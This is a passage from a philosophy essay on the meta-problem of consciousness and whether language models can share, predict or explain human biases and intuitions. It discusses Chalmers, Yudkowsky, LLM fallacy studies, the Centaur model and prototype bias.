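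Chalmers finds a proposal based on colour more promising. A visual system has to keep track of which objects look alike but has little information about their physical properties. It can do this by giving each object a position on a red–green scale, a blue–yellow scale and a brightness scale. Colours then seem like simple qualities that have nothing to do with physics. Introspection might label mental states in a similar way. Chalmers points out that the proposal doesn't explain why people readily accept that objects lack the colours they seem to have, but strongly resist the idea that their own experiences are an illusion.

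Researchers can test such a proposal by building it. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a small program based partly on Chalmers's earlier ideas. As Open Philanthropy describes it, the program's reasoning system can compare the colours it has been shown but has no access to the numbers that encode them. It can answer whether the first colour was the same as the sixth, but when asked whether the fourth colour was "20", it replies that it doesn't know. This is a little like a person who can see that two reds differ but can't describe either. The program is very simple, but its makers know exactly which restriction produces that reply.

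Chalmers doesn't think solving the meta-problem would remove the hard problem. Illusionists, who hold that consciousness involves an illusion produced by introspection, typically think it would. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, objects that each of the main positions can explain in its own way why people report a problem, and that we have no way to tell which explanation is correct. White may be right that these explanations won't settle what consciousness is, but experiments can still rule out particular mechanisms. For example, an explanation that implies people would find beliefs as puzzling as pains is wrong whether or not consciousness is physical.

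### Why a question seems to remain

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives similar advice about any question that seems impossible to answer. In *Righting a Wrong Question* (2008), he replaces "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" The new question has an answer even if there is no free will, because the belief exists and something caused it. Sometimes the causes support the belief. Yudkowsky believes he is wearing socks because he sees light reflected from the socks on his feet. But when a traveller in the desert sees a mirage of a lake, no lake causes what he sees, so the explanation gives him a reason to stop believing in the lake.

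In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky adds that the explanation should describe how the mind produces the belief. Even if our ancestors had more children if they believed in free will, that would not explain what happens in a person's head when they feel free.

Yudkowsky's example of a better explanation is the dispute over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Two people may agree that the tree makes waves in the air and that nobody hears anything, yet still feel that they disagree. He compares the mind to a network in which a central unit is connected to several features. The unit is a useful shortcut because the features usually occur together. When they don't, someone can know every feature and still feel that a question remains, namely whether the central unit should be on or off.

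The idea in these essays also applies to understanding, though that isn't their subject. A person who can explain inflation usually also has a good mental model of it and has felt it make sense, so it would be efficient for the mind to summarise these features as "understands". A chatbot may have some of them without the others. Ines and Paul, the economics teachers, could then agree about every feature of their chatbot and still feel that they hadn't settled whether it understands. This is still only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the question feels real even when Chalmers's method reveals no substantive disagreement.

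Yudkowsky thinks you can tell you have finished with a question when it no longer feels like one. This sign is unreliable because people also lose interest in good questions and feel satisfied with bad answers. Arbital's *Executable philosophy*, which sets out his method more fully, suggests a better test, whether we could program an AI to share our confusion. The test depends on someone *writing* the program. A language model can express puzzlement about free will as well as most undergraduates, but its trainers don't learn from this where the puzzlement comes from.

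### Sharing, predicting and explaining

Chalmers and Yudkowsky both want explanations, but a model might have either of two other abilities that are easy to mistake for explaining. A card puzzle shows the difference. The premises are that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack, and that Sally has a king. The question is whether it follows that Mary has an ace. In one set of data, 60% of people said yes. It doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king while John has the queen and someone else has the jack.

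- A system shares the bias if it also concludes that Mary has an ace.
- It predicts the bias if it can say in advance that most people will conclude this, and how their answers will change if someone changes the puzzle.
- It explains the bias if it can identify what in people's thinking leads them to this conclusion.

A system can have any of these abilities without the others. For example, a logic teacher who never makes the mistake may know from years of marking that most of her students will make it, but not know why.

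Models probably share human biases without being able to explain them. When people make a mistake, they write down the conclusion they reached, and a model that learns to continue their text may learn to reach it too. But they don't write down the process that misled them, because they can't observe it.

The same text may be unusually good data for predicting biases. A psychologist often has a few hundred participants who answer a handful of questions, while a model learns from the arguments, jokes, exam answers and forum quarrels of millions of people, most of whom weren't trying to please an experimenter. However, people who write about a subject aren't typical of people in general. Philosophers and their students have probably written most of what exists about zombies and Mary's room, so a model might be much better at predicting their intuitions than other people's.

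The text also includes psychologists' explanations of many biases. A model can repeat these, which is useful to someone who hasn't read them. To find out whether a model can explain a bias for itself, researchers need to test it on one that nobody has explained yet.

### Mistakes that models share

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the mistakes that the erotetic theory of reasoning predicts for people. According to this theory, people treat a statement containing "or" as if it raised a question with several possible answers. When new information seems to fit one answer, they keep it and drop the rest. For example, suppose people are told that either Sally has a king and Mary has an ace, or John has a queen. If they then learn that Sally has a king, the theory predicts that they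 will forget about John's queen and conclude that Mary has an ace.

The researchers used a program based on the theory to generate 383 problems for which it predicts a specific mistake. They gave the problems unfamiliar subjects so that models were unlikely to have seen them before. In one, an alchemist has found that either cosmic dust transmutes things and vital mercury bends time, or the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that the dust grants immortality. The predicted mistake is to conclude that the mercury affects spirits. This doesn't follow, because the dust could both grant immortality and transmute things, while the mercury bends time but doesn't affect spirits.

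They asked 38 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, what followed from each set of statements, if anything. For each model they calculated

fallacy rate = (wrong answers that match the predicted mistake) / (all wrong answers)

For example, two models might each get 200 problems wrong. If one makes the predicted mistake 40 times and the other 80 times, their fallacy rates are 20% and 40%, even though they are equally accurate.

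The models gave logically correct answers 40.6% of the time on average, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. Models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, were no more accurate on these problems, but more of their mistakes were the ones the theory predicts. The rank correlation between Arena score and fallacy rate was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The order of the statements also affected the models, as it does people. Reversing it significantly reduced the number of fallacies in 27 of the 38 models, and 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies turned into correct answers.

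A correlation of 0.36 is modest, and Richardson and colleagues don't claim that models and people make these mistakes by the same process. They suggest that stronger models may have trained on more examples of faulty human reasoning. Weak models may also make many garbled mistakes that fit no theory, in which case the share of orderly mistakes would rise as models become more coherent, whatever produces them. The researchers didn't give the 383 problems to people, so they compared the models with the theory's predictions of how people would answer. The models are also out of date, and today's might get the problems right. They would then no longer share the fallacies, but they might still be able to predict them, as the logic teacher can.

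Models can also exaggerate a human bias. People tend to judge causing harm as worse than letting the same harm happen. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in the journal *PNAS* that language models showed this bias more strongly than a representative sample of Americans did. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. By comparing models at different stages of training, the researchers traced both biases mainly to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Someone who studied human moral intuitions by questioning these chatbots would therefore have overestimated the first bias and wrongly attributed the second to people.

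### Predicting what people will choose

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues described Centaur, a language model they had trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They collected data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, for instance between two slot machines or two lotteries. They wrote out each experiment in ordinary language and used the results to train an existing model, Llama 3.1 70B, adding a small number of new weights and leaving the old ones unchanged.

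They tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of the training. The score for each choice was

−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model had given to what the person actually chose, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. These averages correspond to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

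Centaur's performance on new kinds of questions matters more for a philosopher's purposes. It still predicted people's choices better than a specialised model when the researchers replaced the spaceships in one experiment with magic carpets, or used three slot machines instead of two. They also excluded all studies of logical reasoning from its training, then tested it on one with questions based on the American law school admission test. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, where lower is better. But questions on that test normally have five options. If these did too, giving every option the same probability would score ln(5) ≈ 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Binz and colleagues report good results on other new tasks, including moral decisions. Still, the law school result suggests that learning how people gamble may not help much in predicting how they reason.

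Centaur's critics mostly object to treating it as a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers who compare only outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that produces the same outputs without thinking. The imaginary programs LOOK-UP and EQUATION raised the same problem. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

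These objections don't affect Centaur's usefulness for prediction. A philosopher who only wants to know how people will respond to a thought experiment can use a good predictor without knowing how it works. But if she wants to know whether their response is a mistake, she has to find out what causes it.

### Models in place of survey participants

Experimental philosophers survey people about thought experiments, which is slow and expensive, so a model that could stand in for the participants would be useful. In an early test, Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5. They couldn't analyse six of them, because the model gave almost exactly the same answer every time to questions that people disagree about. It reproduced the original results in three of the other eight. Newer models may do much better, but researchers should check whether they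 reproduce the amount of disagreement as well as the average answer. If 55% of people say that a machine understands and a model gives that answer every time, its answers match the majority view but don't show that people are almost evenly divided.

Research on the meta-problem shows how a model could misjudge even what most people think. Chalmers assumed, as a first approximation, that problem intuitions are widespread, and he welcomed tests of this assumption. Díaz tested it in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* In the first study, 58 people read that pain always involves activity in a certain region of the brain, and that water always consists of hydrogen and oxygen. They then rated their agreement with various statements on a scale from 1 to 6. 79% agreed that the feeling of pain "is just neural activity" in that region, and 81% agreed that this activity fully explains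 the properties of pain. Participants were about as willing to reduce pain to brain activity as to reduce water to H2O.

The passage about neuroscience may have persuaded them, so in a second study, with 64 people, some participants read less of it or none at all. Most still agreed with both statements, though this time average agreement was lower for pain than for water. From all four studies, Díaz concludes that problem intuitions aren't widespread, and that when people do have them, the causes have nothing to do with the nature of consciousness.

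The samples were small, and people can agree with a sentence in a survey while still feeling some puzzlement. Chalmers notes that people may have an intuition but reject it because they have stronger reasons against it. Even so, a model that had learned about consciousness mainly from people who find it mysterious might have predicted that most participants would disagree. If it then answered the survey with the same sense of mystery, a researcher might take this as confirmation that the intuition is universal, when the model had only learned it from philosophers.

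### Getting an explanation out of a model

Binz and colleagues also describe a case in which a language model helped explain people's choices. In an older experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts rated them positively. The experts' reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. Binz and colleagues gave the data to another model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked it to explain what people were doing.

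One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Psychologists already knew both rules, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had considered combining them. The researchers turned the combined strategy into a mathematical model and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion, on which lower scores are better. The model scored 181.7, better than the three explanations in the original study but much worse than Centaur, which scored 72.5.

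The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted and the new rule hadn't. Suppose the best and worst experts like product A, while everyone except the best expert likes product B. The rule predicts that people will choose B, which has three positive ratings to A's two. But people sometimes chose A in cases like this, so they seemed to care about the best expert even when there was no tie. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new version scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and unlike Centaur it is short enough for a person to understand.

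DeepSeek-R1 went beyond prediction by proposing an explanation that people could test. But it made several suggestions, and the researchers chose this one, found what was wrong with it and fixed it. They also used the same data to revise the rule and to show that the new version fits. A new experiment would be a better test, preferably with products for which the revised rule and its rivals predict different choices. Even if the rule passed that test, this would be a small step towards explaining why people find consciousness puzzling, because psychologists already have a list of simple rules for choosing between products but nothing comparable for philosophical puzzlement.

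### Bias in the typical case

Another proposal depends on models sharing people's biases. In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir suggest using language models to discover the prototypes that people associate with concepts. A prototype represents the typical case, and it can be biased even when the definition is not. They treat it as a set of weights, which for an apple might be 70% red, 25% green and 5% yellow. A language model assigns probabilities like these, learned from what people wrote, to the words that could complete "Apples are the color". The proposal doesn't require the model to understand what an apple is, and Rudolph and colleagues take no position on whether models have concepts in the way people do.

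Their main example is the concept of a nurse. Everyone agrees that a male nurse is a nurse, but people who picture a woman when they hear the word may mistake him for a doctor. In 2017, about 85% of nurses in the United States were women. A model that associated "nurse" with female pronouns 95% of the time would be biased in the sense of being inaccurate. A figure of 85% would be accurate, but it could still mislead someone who relied on it elsewhere, since it depends on how a particular society steers people into jobs. Even a generalisation that is accurate everywhere can lead to unfair treatment. Women are shorter than men on average, but it would be unfair for a coach to leave Jan out of the basketball team for that reason without checking how tall she is or how well she plays.

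Rudolph and colleagues want developers to correct such biases in models, in the hope that people who read the models' output will gradually change their own prototypes. They use the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account, on which bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Removing a bias therefore requires deciding what the unbiased answer would be, and different norms give different answers. A hospital ordering nurses' uniforms in women's sizes needs an accurate figure for how many nurses are women, while a publisher of picture books might prefer half the nurses to be men. One older technique swaps "he" and "she" in the training text, which pushes the model towards equal numbers, but somebody first has to decide that gender is what needs balancing. If developers train models on human feedback instead, somebody has to write the rules that the raters follow. In each case, people have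 to judge what the concept should be like, and they can't get that judgement from the model's output.

Correcting a model also makes it less useful for discovering bias. If developers have trained a chatbot to mention male and female nurses equally often, its stories no longer show whom people picture as a nurse. A researcher could still ask it what percentage of Americans would picture a woman, but she would then be relying on the model to predict the bias rather than share it. An uncorrected model can also exaggerate the bias in its training data. Rudolph and colleagues mention a set of images in which cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on it increased the difference to 68%. So researchers would have to compare a model's prototypes with people's before trusting them.

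The weights also don't show how people explain the association. Two people may both think of pit bulls as aggressive, though one blames the breed and the other blames bad owners. A campaigner who wants to change the concept would need to know which explanation is more common.

### What would count as success

Published experiments are a poor test of whether a model can predict people's intuitions, because its training data may include the results. Researchers should instead record the model's predictions about new cases before collecting people's answers.

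As an invented example, suppose researchers want to know why people still ask whether something really understands when they already know everything else about it. One explanation, based on Yudkowsky's central unit, is that the question seems to remain when only some of the features that normally occur together are present. Another is that people want to reserve understanding for human beings. The researchers write two descriptions of a person and two of a machine. In each pair, one description includes ability, an inner model and experience, while the other leaves the person or machine without some of these. Participants read one description and rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they feel that a question remains about whether the person or machine understands. Ratings should be higher when features are missing, for people and machines alike, if the first explanation is right, and higher for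 machines, even when nothing is missing, if the second is right.

Suppose a model predicts average ratings of 3, 7, 3 and 7 for the four descriptions, and people's ratings turn out to be 3, 6, 4 and 7. The model's average error is

(0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

Someone who predicted 5 every time would have had an average error of 1.5. It would be fairer to compare the model's predictions with psychologists' predictions, and the model would have to do well in many such studies, because anyone could predict four numbers well by luck.

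Accurate predictions wouldn't show that the model could explain the ratings. To explain them, it would have to propose a cause and describe an experiment that could disprove it. For example, it might suggest that the feeling should weaken if people first learn separate words for the features, like Chalmers's "b-understanding" and "e-understanding", because they would no longer need a single summary. If people are only protecting their own status, new words should make little difference. A proposal that survived several such experiments would help clarify the concept, even if the model shared the bias.

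People would then have to decide whether the explanation settled the question. Ines and Paul might conclude that there was nothing left to find out about their chatbot, and stop arguing. Someone who thinks "understand" is a bedrock concept could reply, as Chalmers does about consciousness, that explaining why people believe there is a further question doesn't show that there isn't one.
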